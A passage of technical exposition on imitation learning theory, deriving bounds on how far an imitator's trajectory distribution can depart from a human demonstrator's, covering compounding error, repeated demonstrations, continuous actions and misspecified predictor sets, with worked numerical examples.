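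*On f-Divergences* (2018) gives the inequality as |P − Q| ≤ 2√(1 − e^(−KL)), where |P − Q| is twice the total variation, as is Hutter's absolute distance.

### Hellinger distance

The squared Hellinger distance, H² = Σₓ (√P(x) − √Q(x))², leads to a simple formula that works well for rare events. Expanding the square gives H² = 2 − 2B. Since B ≥ e^(−KL/2),

H² ≤ 2(1 − e^(−KL/2)) ≤ KL.

Like KL, the squared Hellinger distance cannot grow when a trajectory is reduced to a yes or a no. So

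(√P(E) − √Q(E))² + (√(1 − P(E)) − √(1 − Q(E)))² ≤ H².

Dropping the second square leaves |√P(E) − √Q(E)|² ≤ H² ≤ KL, or

Q(E) ≤ (√P(E) + √KL)².

For P(E) = 10⁻⁶ and KL = 0.01, the bound is (0.001 + 0.1)² = 0.0102, within 3 per cent of the exact limit of 0.00996. Unlike the exact limit, the bound can be computed without a numerical search.

The formula is less accurate for common events because the dropped square is not small for them. Keeping that square recovers the exact answer when P(E) = 0. The affinity of the two yes-or-no outcomes is then √(1 − Q(E)), which must be at least e^(−KL/2), and squaring both sides gives Q(E) ≤ 1 − e^(−KL) again.

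Hellinger distance is also useful when KL is infinite or unknown. If the imitator gives probability zero to something the human does once in a billion trajectories, KL(P‖Q) is infinite, but H² may be tiny. Some theorems about imitators trained with log loss, including one from Foster and colleagues, bound H² directly, so the inequality for √P(E) and √Q(E) applies without a bound on KL.

### The conversions in numbers

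The table gives the upper limit on Q(E) for an event with P(E) = 0. The first column of figures uses the log N bound on KL for a thousand predictors. The second uses a KL of 0.01, which usually takes repeated demonstrations to reach.

| Conversion | KL = log 1000 = 6.91 | KL = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Pinsker, √(KL/2) | 1.86 (no information) | 0.0707 |
| Bretagnolle–Huber, √(1 − e^(−KL)) | 0.9995 | 0.0998 |
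| Tsybakov's weaker version, 1 − ½e^(−KL) | 0.9995 | 0.505 |
| Hellinger, KL | 6.91 (no information) | 0.0100 |
| Two-outcome KL, 1 − e^(−KL) | 0.999 | 0.00995 |

The choice of inequality matters a great deal when the divergence is 0.01 nats, where Pinsker's inequality overstates the risk by a factor of seven and Bretagnolle–Huber by a factor of ten. It hardly matters at 6.91 nats, because even the exact limit allows the event in 999 out of 1,000 rollouts.

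With KL fixed at 0.01, the ranking depends on how often the human causes the event:

| P(E) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Hellinger | Two-outcome KL (exact limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0707 | 0.0998 | 0.0100 | 0.00995 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0707 | 0.0998 | 0.0102 | 0.00996 |
| 0.001 | 0.0717 | 0.1008 | 0.0173 | 0.0135 |
| 0.01 | 0.0807 | 0.1098 | 0.0400 | 0.0311 |
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.600 | 0.651 | 0.570 |

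When P(E) is one half, Pinsker's inequality is almost exact and the Hellinger formula is the worst of the four bounds. The order reverses for the rare events that matter most to safety. Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber add the same amount to P(E) whatever its value, because they bound the largest difference in probability over all events, which may occur at an event other than E.

An updating mixture that contains the human's policy satisfies something stronger than a KL bound, namely Q(x) ≥ P(x)/N for every trajectory. Summing over the trajectories outside E gives

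Q(E) ≤ 1 − (1 − P(E))/N.

For P(E) = 0 this bound is 1 − 1/N, the same as before, but for common events it is tighter. With a thousand predictors and P(E) = 0.5, it guarantees that the imitator avoids E with probability at least 0.0005, whereas the two-outcome KL bound, with a divergence of log 1000, guarantees only 0.00000025. When the trajectory-by-trajectory inequality is available, it is therefore better to apply it directly than to convert it to a KL bound first.

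### Chain rule first, then Pinsker

Converting the log loss at each step to total variation and adding up the results gives a valid bound, but it can be far too large.

To see why it is valid, imagine the human and the imitator acting side by side, with their random choices matched so that they agree as often as possible. As long as they have agreed so far, and the environment gives both the same observations, they share a history that the human could have produced. The chance that they part at the next step is the total variation between their one-step policies on that history. Polyanskiy and Wu show that the total variation between two distributions is the smallest probability, over all ways of matching the draws, that the two draws differ. Hence

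TV(P, Q) ≤ Σₜ E_P [ TV( p(· | hₜ), q(· | hₜ) ) ].

Let κₜ be the expected one-step KL at step t. By the chain rule, the κₜ sum to KL(P‖Q). Pinsker's inequality, averaged over histories, bounds the expected total variation distance at step t by √(κₜ/2). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these bounds sum to at most √(T · KL(P‖Q)/2), with equality when all the κₜ are equal. Applying Pinsker's inequality once, to the total KL, bounds the total variation distance between P and Q by √(KL(P‖Q)/2), which is smaller than the Cauchy–Schwarz bound by a factor of √T.

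If a total KL of 0.01 is spread evenly over T = 10,000 steps, each step has a KL of 10⁻⁶ and a total variation of at most 0.000707. Adding the 10,000 per-step bounds gives 7.07, which is useless as a bound because a probability is never more than 1. Converting the total KL to total variation once, at the end, gives a bound of 0.0707.

The excess remains even when each one-step term is computed exactly. Suppose a clerk approves each request with probability 0.5 and the imitator approves each with probability 0.500707. The one-step total variation is exactly 0.000707 and the one-step KL is 10⁻⁶, so the total variations sum to 7.07 over 10,000 requests. But the imitator approves only about 7 more requests than the clerk on average, while each total has a standard deviation of 50. By the normal approximation, the total variation between the two trajectory laws is about 0.056. The sum is much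 larger because the matching argument treats any single disagreement as a complete failure to match, even though the two records as a whole have almost the same distribution.

*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* reports the same growth, with a bound of order √(T · KL) on the summed one-step total variations. It criticises earlier analyses that measure a model's error by this sum for introducing a dependence on sequence length.

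Foster and colleagues find a related looseness in the classical analysis of behavior cloning, which trains an imitator to predict recorded actions. That analysis bounds the average error per step, then multiplies it by the number of steps, T, and by the range of the total reward. If each step can earn up to one unit of reward, the range also grows with T, so the bound on lost reward grows with T². Each of the two inequalities in the argument is tight in general on its own. For a deterministic demonstrator and a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, they remove one factor of T by analysing log loss over whole trajectories.

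Summing over steps does not make the bound grow with the number of steps if one avoids the square root. Suppose the human is deterministic and the imitator departs from her action with probability δ at a given step. The one-step KL is −log(1 − δ), which is at least δ. The probability of any departure during the trajectory is then at most the sum of the expected δ's, which is at most KL(P‖Q). With a KL of 0.01, the stepwise sum gives a bound of 0.01, compared with 0.00995 from the zero-probability bound on the whole trajectory.

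A published bound on total variation may apply to only a single step. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* applies Pinsker's inequality at each state and averages over states, so it bounds the average difference between two policies in one decision. In its simulations, the bound was about ten times too large when KL was small. Extending it to a trajectory of 10,000 steps would mean multiplying it by 10,000. Summing the KL values first and converting the total once avoids this multiplication.

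## Long rollouts and repeated demonstrations

Once an imitator departs from the human's behavior, it faces unfamiliar histories, where it is more likely to make another error and reach even less familiar ones. Researchers call this compounding error, and it is the standard objection to training an imitator only on recorded demonstrations. In the classical analysis, the resulting loss grows with the square of the number of steps.

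### Where the square comes from

The count comes from *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010). Suppose the human is deterministic and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the imitator picks a different action from the human's at step t, on histories generated by the human, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the T steps.

Let the two act side by side. They share a history until they first disagree, so the chance that the first disagreement falls at step t is at most εₜ. After that, nothing constrains the imitator. In the worst case it pays 1 on each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onward, where the human would have paid nothing. Adding up the steps gives

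extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = T²ε.

The bound has two factors of T because the imitator can make a mistake at any of T steps, and each mistake can add cost at up to T steps. If every εₜ equals ε, the first sum is εT(T + 1)/2, about half the final bound. The extra cost cannot exceed T, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε.

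The quadratic growth can occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula from Matti Kääriäinen for the expected number of mistakes in a sequence where each output depends on the one before. Suppose a clerk with two forms always uses the same one as last time, and an imitator looks up the last form used but switches to the other by mistake with probability 0.0001. On the clerk's records, the imitator makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per thousand steps. When it acts alone, one mistake puts the wrong form on the record, and it keeps using that form until a second mistake switches it back. The formula then gives an average of 47 mistakes in a run of a thousand steps.

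In some tasks, mistakes are easier to recover from. Ross and colleagues let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the human takes over immediately afterwards. If the imitator's error rate is ε on the histories it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uTε, which grows linearly in T when u stays small. Their algorithm DAgger aims for a low error rate on those histories, but it requires a human who is available to answer questions. It lets the imitator act, asks the human what she would have done at each history the imitator reached, adds her answers to the training data and repeats.

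The T²ε bound also takes the error rate as given and does not include the number of demonstrations needed to reach it. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, a learner needs only one demonstration to match the human exactly.

### Why the trajectory-level KL already includes compounding

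P and Q are distributions over whole trajectories, so Q already describes everything the imitator does after an error. Let E be the event that the imitator departs from a deterministic human at least once. E has probability zero under P, so Q(E) ≤ 1 − e^(−KL). Later errors occur on trajectories already in E, so they cannot raise Q(E).

If a trajectory's total cost lies between 0 and C, the extra cost is at most C · Q(E). If each step costs at most 1, C equals T, and the extra cost is at most T · KL. The classical bound, T²ε, equals T · (Tε), where Tε is the expected number of departures on the human's histories. By the same stepwise sum as before, Tε is at most the KL, so the KL already accounts for one of the two factors of T.

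In the forms example, the KL over a thousand steps is 0.1 nats. The bound T(1 − e^(−KL)) limits the extra cost to about 95, which is above the 47 mistakes the imitator makes on average. Multiplying by another factor of T would count the consequences of each slip twice.

Long rollouts are still not safe for an imitator with a fixed error rate per step, because its KL grows in proportion to T and the cost bound grows with T². An updating mixture avoids this growth because its total KL is at most log N, so its average KL per step is at most log N / T.

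When a paper bounds the KL of each step separately, the final bound again depends on whether the KLs are added before or after converting to total variation. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) starts from an average one-step KL of ε and bounds the loss in value by a constant times √ε times the square of the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count. For T steps with a KL of ε each and rewards of up to 1 per step, adding the KLs first and then converting the total gives a bound of T√(Tε/2), which grows with the horizon to the power 3/2.

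### From log N to log N / n

With a thousand predictors, the KL bound is 6.9 nats, which still allows the imitator, in 999 rollouts out of 1,000, to do something the human never does. Repeated demonstrations shrink this bound. Suppose the human performs the task n times, starting afresh each time, so that the trajectories x₁, …, xₙ are independent draws from P. The mixture predicts her throughout and carries its weights from one episode into the next. Let Qᵢ be the distribution of the trajectory the mixture would produce if it acted in place of the human in episode i, still updating its weights within the episode.

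The regret bound covers all nT steps at once, because the proof takes no notice of where one episode ends and the next begins. If one of the N predictors equals the human's policy, then

Σᵢ log [ P(xᵢ) / Qᵢ(xᵢ) ] ≤ log N.

Qᵢ depends only on the first i − 1 demonstrations, and xᵢ is independent of them. The expected value of the i-th term is therefore the expected value of KL(P‖Qᵢ), and

Σᵢ E[ KL(P‖Qᵢ) ] ≤ log N.

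Dividing by n shows that the average of the n expected divergences is at most log N / n.

A bound on the average divergence does not apply to any particular predictor, including the most recent one, Qₙ, which would be the natural one to deploy. The divergence can also rise from one episode to the next. Suppose each episode is a single request, the clerk approves with probability 0.5, and three predictors give approval probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The mixture starts at 0.5, so its first KL is zero. It then moves to 0.713 after an approval or 0.287 after a referral, and its second KL is 0.100 nats in either case.

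One solution is to pick an index I uniformly at random from 1 to n and deploy Q_I. Its expected KL divergence is the average of the n expected divergences, so it is at most log N / n. Ross and colleagues note that DAgger's guarantee similarly holds for a policy drawn at random from those produced during training.

The other solution is to deploy the average law, Q̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ Qᵢ. The function −log is convex, which means that its value at an average is at most the average of its values. For every trajectory x,

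−log Q̄(x) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ [ −log Qᵢ(x) ].

Adding log P(x) to both sides and averaging over the human's trajectories gives KL(P‖Q̄) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ KL(P‖Qᵢ), so the expected KL of Q̄ is again at most log N / n. To act according to Q̄, the imitator draws a new index at the start of each rollout and keeps it until the end. When there will be many rollouts, this is safer than drawing one index for the whole deployment, because a single draw could select Q₁, which is based on no demonstrations, and every rollout would then come from it.

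The table shows the bounds for a thousand predictors. The last column is the limit on the probability of an event that the human never causes.

| Demonstrations, n | Expected KL, log N / n | Total variation, by Pinsker | Probability of an event with P(E) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | no information | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.19 | 0.067 |
| 10,000 | 0.00069 | 0.019 | 0.00069 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0019 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

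After a million demonstrations, the imitator causes such an event in at most one rollout in 145,000 on average. Total variation alone gives a weaker bound of about one in 540.

N has little effect on these figures as long as the predictors can be listed. Going from a thousand predictors to a million only doubles the number of demonstrations needed. With a mixture over computer programs, however, a bound of about 5.5 million nats replaces log N for a one-megabyte program, and reaching a KL of 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ would take about 800 billion demonstrations.

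All these figures are averages over the demonstrations the human might have given. Markov's inequality gives a looser bound for a single training run. With probability at least 95 per cent, the KL is at most twenty times its expected value, here 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

The argument also requires each demonstration to come from the same P that applies at deployment. If the clerk learns or tires over the million episodes, or if the requests differ at deployment, the log N bound on total regret can still hold, but the average regret over past episodes may be only weak evidence about the next rollout.

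### One trained policy instead of a mixture

Most imitators in practice are single networks that designers train once and then freeze. Foster and colleagues analyze this case. Their learner picks, from a class Π of N candidate policies that includes the human's, the policy with the lowest total log loss on n demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between its trajectory law and the human's satisfies

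H² ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n.

In the proof, P_π is the trajectory law of policy π, and B(π) = 1 − H²/2 is its affinity with P.

1. For a fixed policy π, the average of √(P_π(x)/P(x)) over the human's trajectories is at most B(π). Over n independent demonstrations, the product of the n ratios therefore averages at most B(π)ⁿ.
2. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds B(π)ⁿ · N/δ with probability at most δ/N. So with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the N policies exceeds its own limit.
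3. The chosen policy gives the demonstrations at least as much probability as the human's policy does, because hers was among the candidates. Its product is therefore at least 1, and B(π)ⁿ · N/δ must be at least 1 as well. Taking logarithms and using log B ≤ B − 1 = −H²/2 gives the bound.

For a thousand policies, a million demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, about seven times smaller than the 95 per cent bound on the mixture's KL. The policy can also stay frozen during its rollouts. But the bound covers only Hellinger distance, and the chosen policy's KL may still be infinite.

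Foster and colleagues then use this distance to bound the lost reward. If the human is deterministic and the total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and R, the imitator's expected reward falls short of hers by at most 4R · H², and hence 8R log(2N/δ) / n. With R = 1, a thousand policies and 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 0.0085, regardless of the number of steps. If each step can earn up to one unit, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T. Some growth with T is unavoidable in this case, since they construct a problem with only two candidate policies in which every method, even one that can query the human during training, loses at least a constant times T/n in expectation.

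For a human who acts at random, the guarantee is weaker. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, multiplied by a measure of how much the reward varies with her random choices, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. Suppose a clerk approves half of all requests, and a predictor gives approval a probability of 50.5 per cent. Ten thousand independent requests provide on average only about 0.5 nats of evidence for distinguishing the two, so a learner can easily choose the wrong one. If each approval earns one unit, that mistake changes the expected reward by 0.005 per request, which is half of 1/√n. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this slower rate in general.

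The slower rate applies to average reward, but not to an event E that the human never causes. When P(E) = 0, the Hellinger inequality for single events gives Q(E) ≤ H², so the imitator causes E with probability at most 2 log(N/δ) / n, even if the human's other choices are random. With the figures above, that is at most one rollout in 50,000.

### How N can grow with T

A bound without an explicit T can still depend on T through N. Suppose a designer considers 1,000 rules for each step and allows for the human following a different rule at every step. A trajectory of 100 steps then has 1,000¹⁰⁰ combinations of rules, so log N is 691 nats, compared with 6.9 if one rule applied throughout. A policy that reuses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, avoids this growth in N.

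Whether the human's rule can change from step to step explains most of the apparent conflict between Foster and colleagues and earlier work. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that behavior cloning loses at most about |S|T²/n in reward when there are |S| possible states, and that this dependence on T is optimal. The dependence is quadratic when the human can follow a different rule at each step. If she follows one rule throughout, Foster and colleagues' bound is linear in T.

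They also describe cases where questioning the human helps for reasons unrelated to the length of the trajectory. In one, her first action follows a complicated random rule, but a simple second action can make up for getting the first one wrong. A learner that watches recordings has to learn the complicated rule, whereas one that can ask her what to do after its own first action only has to learn the simple correction. The construction is somewhat contrived, as they acknowledge, but people do many tasks in fussy ways that don't affect the outcome.

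### What the 2024 experiments found

Foster and colleagues tested the theory in 2024 by training new networks to imitate existing ones. Each imitator had the same architecture as its expert, so it could represent the expert's policy. They varied the number of demonstrations and the length of the trajectories, and rescaled rewards so that total reward did not increase with trajectory length.

Trajectories ranged from 50 to 500 steps in both Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk by moving its joints, and BeamRider, an Atari game with nine actions. The experts were deterministic, always taking their average or most probable action. The loss in reward was largely independent of trajectory length in Walker2d and fell slightly with length in BeamRider. Foster and colleagues conjecture that longer demonstrations help because they contain more examples of the same policy.

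In the text-generation test, a small transformer learned from another to close a string of brackets in the correct order, earning a reward of 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the loss increased with the length of the string. The increase was smaller in a driving game with obstacles. Foster and colleagues attribute both increases to longer tasks being harder and needing more complex policies, which means a larger log N. As evidence, they report that a measure based on the size of the expert's weights rose sharply with length for the brackets and only a little for the driving game. That measure is an indirect stand-in for log N, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

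Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider demonstrations in which each recorded action has a probability η of coming from a noise distribution instead of from the expert worth copying. The bounds above still apply to imitating the noisy demonstrator. But to match the clean expert from recordings alone, the number of demonstrations has to grow exponentially with T once η exceeds roughly 1/T. At 1 per cent noise and 1,000 steps, only about one demonstration in 23,000 contains no noise.

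A learner that can query the same noisy expert on its own histories needs only polynomially many rounds, if it knows the noise level and distribution. Sriraman and colleagues tested this on modular addition and school-level mathematics problems. Their interactive method did much better than behavior cloning when the noise was high and about as well when it was low.

### Continuous actions

Robots choose continuous actions, such as steering angles and motor torques, instead of picking from a list, and the guarantees can fail completely in this setting. Suppose the human always steers at exactly 12 degrees in a given situation and the imitator always steers at 12.0001. The two never take the same action, so the total variation is 1 and the forward KL is infinite, even though the imitator is an excellent copy in practice.

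*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that more data does not always help. From n noiseless samples, a learner can estimate a smooth one-dimensional rule to within about 1/n, yet the probability that it chooses exactly the right action can remain zero. The log N bound still holds if the human's exact rule is one of the N predictors, but with continuous actions the possible rules usually form a continuum, so a finite list is unlikely to contain the right one.

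The remaining hope is that nearly correct actions lead to nearly correct trajectories, and this can fail even in systems that look harmless. In a simplified example from Simchowitz and colleagues, a state x should stay near zero and follows

xₜ₊₁ = ±ρ xₜ + uₜ,

where u is the imitator's action, ρ is slightly above 1 and the sign never changes. The demonstrations do not reveal the sign. An imitator that reacts smoothly to small deviations chooses approximately u = kx for some k, so each step multiplies the deviation by k + ρ or by k − ρ. Whatever k is, one of these has size at least ρ. With ρ = 1.05, the wrong sign turns an initial error of 0.001 into at least 0.13 after 100 steps.

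That example is unstable without control, but the main theorem covers systems in which disturbances die out on their own. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks where a learner can achieve a small average error on the human's data. On these tasks, any smooth imitator that is deterministic, or whose noise does not depend on the state, can still incur a cost at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times that error, up to a cap. For unstable systems, they prove growth of 2ᵀ, again up to a cap, for every method that learns from demonstrations alone. In their simulations, the cost of rollouts rose during training even as the error on held-out demonstrations fell.

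These are worst-case results, and Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth. Simchowitz and colleagues also report that behavior cloning avoids exponential growth if the human's own trajectories vary enough to show how she corrects small deviations. In their simulations of a stable system, action chunking (committing to several actions at a time) avoided it too. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies.

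Rounding each action to one of finitely many values makes log loss usable again, but it introduces a rounding error that no amount of data removes. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this error can compound exponentially. Cao and Xie (2026) show in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that its effect grows only polynomially with T if the system is stable and the rounded policy changes smoothly from state to state. Simple binning tends to preserve this smoothness, but a learned rounding scheme can destroy it even when its error on the demonstrations is small.

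### A single life without restarts

The step from log N to log N / n required the task to start afresh each time, and many tasks do not. For example, a clerk who runs an office for thirty years produces one long history, and the thirtieth year is not an independent repetition of the first.

The total KL is still at most log N, even over an infinite future. It is a sum of one-step terms that are never negative, so the sum of the terms after step t tends to zero as t grows. This remaining sum is the expected KL between the human's entire future after step t and the future that an updating imitator would produce if it took over then. So if the human keeps acting for long enough before the imitator takes over, the imitator will copy her closely from then on, however long it runs.

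The bound does not limit how long that takes. Suppose two predictors agree with the clerk on every request until a new tax law comes into force, after which one follows the new rule, as she does, and the other keeps to the old one. The mixture's KL is zero until the law changes, and the whole log 2 comes from the first request that the law affects. The total is the same whether the law changes in ten years or in a thousand. With repeated episodes, every demonstration tests the imitator on the task it will later perform, but here years of perfect prediction give no evidence about how to act once the predictors disagree, and they could disagree about whether to take a catastrophic action.

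The weights partly indicate how far the imitator may still depart from the human. If the true predictor has weight w after a particular history, and the imitator keeps updating, the KL over the whole future from that point is at most log(1/w). At w = 0.99, that is about 0.01 nats. In the tax example, w stays at one half until the law changes, so the bound stays at log 2. When the weight is spread over several predictors, the record has not ruled out later errors, though the predictors may agree forever. An overseer does not know which predictor is the true one, so even a weight of 0.99 on the leading predictor is reassuring only if that predictor is the true one.

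A designer can get something like a per-block rate by choosing the moment of handover at random. The designer divides 6.9 million steps of the human's life into 6,900 blocks of 1,000 steps, draws one block at random in advance, and lets the imitator replace her for that block only. The KLs of all the blocks sum to at most 6.9 nats in expectation, so the expected KL of the drawn block is at most about 0.001 nats. The blocks need not be independent, but the bound covers only one block at a random time, and the human must be there to take over again afterwards.

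## When none of the predictors is the human

The KL bounds so far have assumed that one of the N predictors equals the human's policy. With trained networks, this is almost never true, and statisticians call such a set of predictors misspecified. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for misspecification. A network may be too small to represent the distribution of all text on the internet, or too weak to copy the powerful model it is trained to imitate. A robot's policy may react only to the current state, while the person it imitates remembers the whole history. The regret bound still holds, but it only compares the mixture with the best network available, which also makes errors.

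### A second term in the bound

Let Pᵢ again be the law of trajectories when predictor i acts throughout. On every sequence, the mixture's log loss exceeds that of predictor i by at most log N. Subtracting the human's own log loss from both sides turns each loss into a log ratio:

log [ P(x) / Q(x) ] ≤ log [ P(x) / Pᵢ(x) ] + log N.

This holds for every i, so we can average over the human's trajectories and then choose the predictor that makes the right side smallest:

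KL(P‖Q) ≤ minᵢ KL(P‖Pᵢ) + log N.

If some predictor equals the human's policy, the first term is zero and the bound reduces to the earlier one. Otherwise, by the chain rule, the first term is a sum of T one-step errors, and it grows with T as long as the best predictor keeps making them. Suppose the clerk approves half of all requests and the best predictor gives approval a probability of 52.2 per cent. The error is about 0.001 nats per step. Over 10,000 steps it adds up to about 10 nats, more than the 6.9 nats that log N contributes for a thousand predictors.

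More demonstrations do not remove the minᵢ KL(P‖Pᵢ) term. Repeating the argument over n episodes, as in the realizable case, bounds the average expected KL by minᵢ KL(P‖Pᵢ) + (log N)/n. After a million demonstrations, (log N)/n is 0.0000069 nats, but the first term is still 10 nats. Under a bound of 10 nats, the imitator could cause an event that the human never causes, and do so in all but one of 22,000 rollouts. Those 10 nats may consist entirely of harmless differences in habit or wording, but we can't tell that from the KL divergence alone.

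A better set of predictors does help. Going from a thousand predictors to a million adds 6.9 nats to log N. Over 10,000 steps, an improvement of just 0.0007 nats per step in how close the best predictor is to the human offsets this increase. With n repeated demonstrations, the added term falls to 6.9/n. For long trajectories, the quality of the best predictor therefore matters much more than the size of N.

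Demonstrations can even make a misspecified mixture worse. Suppose the clerk tosses a coin each morning to choose between two forms and then uses the same form all day. The two predictors are "always form A" and "always form B". Neither is her policy, and each has an infinite KL divergence because it rules out half of what she does. Yet an equal mixture that updates during the day matches her exactly, because it gives each form probability 1/2 for the first request and then repeats whichever form she used. If the mixture is updated on a day when she used form A and its weights carry over to the next day, "always form B" has zero weight, and the mixture's KL divergence jumps from zero to infinity. The bound still holds because its first term was infinite from the start.

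### Log loss can choose the wrong network

For a single trained network, Rohatgi and colleagues measure a candidate's distance from the human by the squared Hellinger distance between whole trajectories. They show that the candidate with the lowest log loss can be further from the human than the closest candidate by a factor of order T log W. W is an upper limit on how many times more probable an action can be under the human's policy than under a candidate's, across all candidates and histories.

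Two networks are enough to produce this effect. This example applies their construction to the clerk, who handles 100 requests a day. One day in a thousand is an audit day, when she refers every request. On all other days she approves every request, including the 23 per cent of days she spends at a branch office. Both networks have access to the type of day.

- Network A copies her exactly except on audit days, when it refers each request with a probability of only 0.1.
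- Network B copies her exactly except at the branch office, where it refers the first request with probability 0.2.

| | KL from the clerk | Squared Hellinger distance | Days on which it departs from her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.230 | 0.002 | 0.1% |
| Network B | 0.051 | 0.049 | 4.6% |

Given enough demonstrations, log loss selects network B, although B departs from the clerk 46 times as often as A and its squared Hellinger distance is 24 times larger. On an audit day, network A loses log 10 = 2.3 nats on each of the 100 requests, or 230 nats. In squared Hellinger distance, the same day counts as one failure, worth at most 2 however many requests it contains. With 200 requests a day, network A's KL would double while its Hellinger distance stayed the same, so network B could make about twice as many errors elsewhere and still be selected. If network A gave referrals on audit days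 probability zero, its log loss would be infinite and the ratio would have no limit.

Whether network B is the worse choice for safety depends on which event counts as the disaster. If it is approving a payment on an audit day, network A causes it on one day in a thousand and B never does. If it is a needless referral, A is safer. Log loss puts great weight on covering everything the human does, which is the right priority in some tasks.

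Rohatgi and colleagues also ask whether a different training method can avoid the factor of T. They show that when each step has its own set of candidate rules, any method that chooses among them one step at a time faces a factor of order T, even if it knows the human's policy exactly. But the closest candidate in their construction has a squared Hellinger distance of 2⁻ᵀ, so for a hundred steps the amplified error they prove is still far too small to matter.

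The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, reduces the factor to a constant. It compares every candidate with every rival on whole trajectories and picks the candidate whose worst comparison is best. Each comparison replaces the logarithm with a function that stays between −1 and 1, so no single day can dominate the result. This nested search is impractical for large families of networks. Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor for a simple family of next-token models with fixed features. But with an explicit list of a thousand predictors, the ρ-estimator needs only about a million comparisons, so a designer with such a list can avoid the amplification.

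### A constant factor in KL

*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. It measures both the learned policy and the best candidate by KL. Let P̂ be the trajectory law of the policy with the lowest log loss on n demonstrations. If each candidate uses one rule at every step, then with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to an unspecified constant,

KL(P‖P̂) ≲ (1 + ε) minᵢ KL(P‖Pᵢ) + ((1 + ε)²/ε) · (TG + 1) log(N/δ) / n,

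where ε is any positive number. A smaller ε brings the first factor closer to 1 at the price of a larger second term. The factor on the best candidate's error no longer depends on T. Instead T appears in the second term, the estimation error, which shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The paper argues that this is the better place for it, since more data can offset it.

G is the upper limit on the one-step log ratio, log(p/fᵢ), over all candidates, histories and actions, so it plays the role of log W. If G is finite, every candidate must give each action at least e^(−G) times the human's probability for it. With G = 1, that factor is about 37 per cent, which is very restrictive. Networks that assign a positive probability to every token usually satisfy the condition for some G, but that G may be large.

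A designer can force the condition to hold by blending each candidate with uniformly random choice, but this makes the imitator less safe. Blending in 0.1 per cent of random choice over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens caps G at 17.7 nats, but it also makes the imitator pick about ten tokens at random in a trajectory of 10,000. G only limits how far a candidate's probability can fall below the human's. A candidate may give any amount of probability to an action that the human would never take, as long as it leaves enough for the actions she does take.

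The estimation term grows with T partly because the method must choose a single policy. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) construct a family of policies that contains the true policy and has one parameter, ranging from −1 to 1. For every method that outputs a member of the family, there is a true policy for which the KL is at least T/(4n) with probability at least 1/4. With T = 10,000 steps and n = 1,000 demonstrations, this lower bound is 2.5 nats.

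An updating mixture does much better on the same family. Its predictors can be 20 million evenly spaced values of the parameter. The true policy probably lies between two of them, so the mixture is misspecified, but the nearest predictor is within 0.001 nats of it over the whole trajectory. The log of 20 million is 16.8, so after 1,000 demonstrations, the mixture averaged over episodes has an expected KL of at most 0.001 + 16.8/1,000, or about 0.018 nats. However, computing 20 million predictions at every step would take a lot of compute, and with many parameters the grid becomes too large to use.

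The mixture's bound also has a factor of exactly 1 on the best predictor's error. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* proves that no method that must output one of the candidates can achieve this factor with high probability while its remaining error shrinks like 1/n. In the worst case, the extra error is at least a constant times T/√n with some fixed probability. This result doesn't apply to the mixture because it is not one of the candidates and its bound covers only the expected KL.

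### Why the two results agree

The two papers describe the same training method but measure its result differently. In the clerk's example, log loss selects network B, which has the lowest KL, so the factor is 1 when measured by KL. But B is 24 times worse than the alternative when measured by Hellinger distance.

We can derive the factor of T in a few lines if we assume unlimited data, so that log loss selects the candidate with the lowest KL. Call that candidate b, and let a be the candidate closest to the human in Hellinger distance.

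1. Squared Hellinger distance never exceeds KL, so H²(P, P_b) ≤ KL(P‖P_b).
2. Log loss preferred b to a, so KL(P‖P_b) ≤ KL(P‖P_a).
3. If the ratio P(x)/P_a(x) never exceeds V, then KL(P‖P_a) ≤ (2 + log V) · H²(P, P_a), as a term-by-term comparison of the two sums shows. Each step contributes a factor of at most W to the ratio, so log V is at most T log W.

Together, these steps give H²(P, P_b) ≤ (2 + T log W) · H²(P, P_a). Step 2 gives the constant factor in KL, and the dependence on T enters in step 3, when we convert KL back to Hellinger distance. For the two networks, the chain is 0.049 ≤ 0.051 ≤ 0.230 ≤ 0.46.

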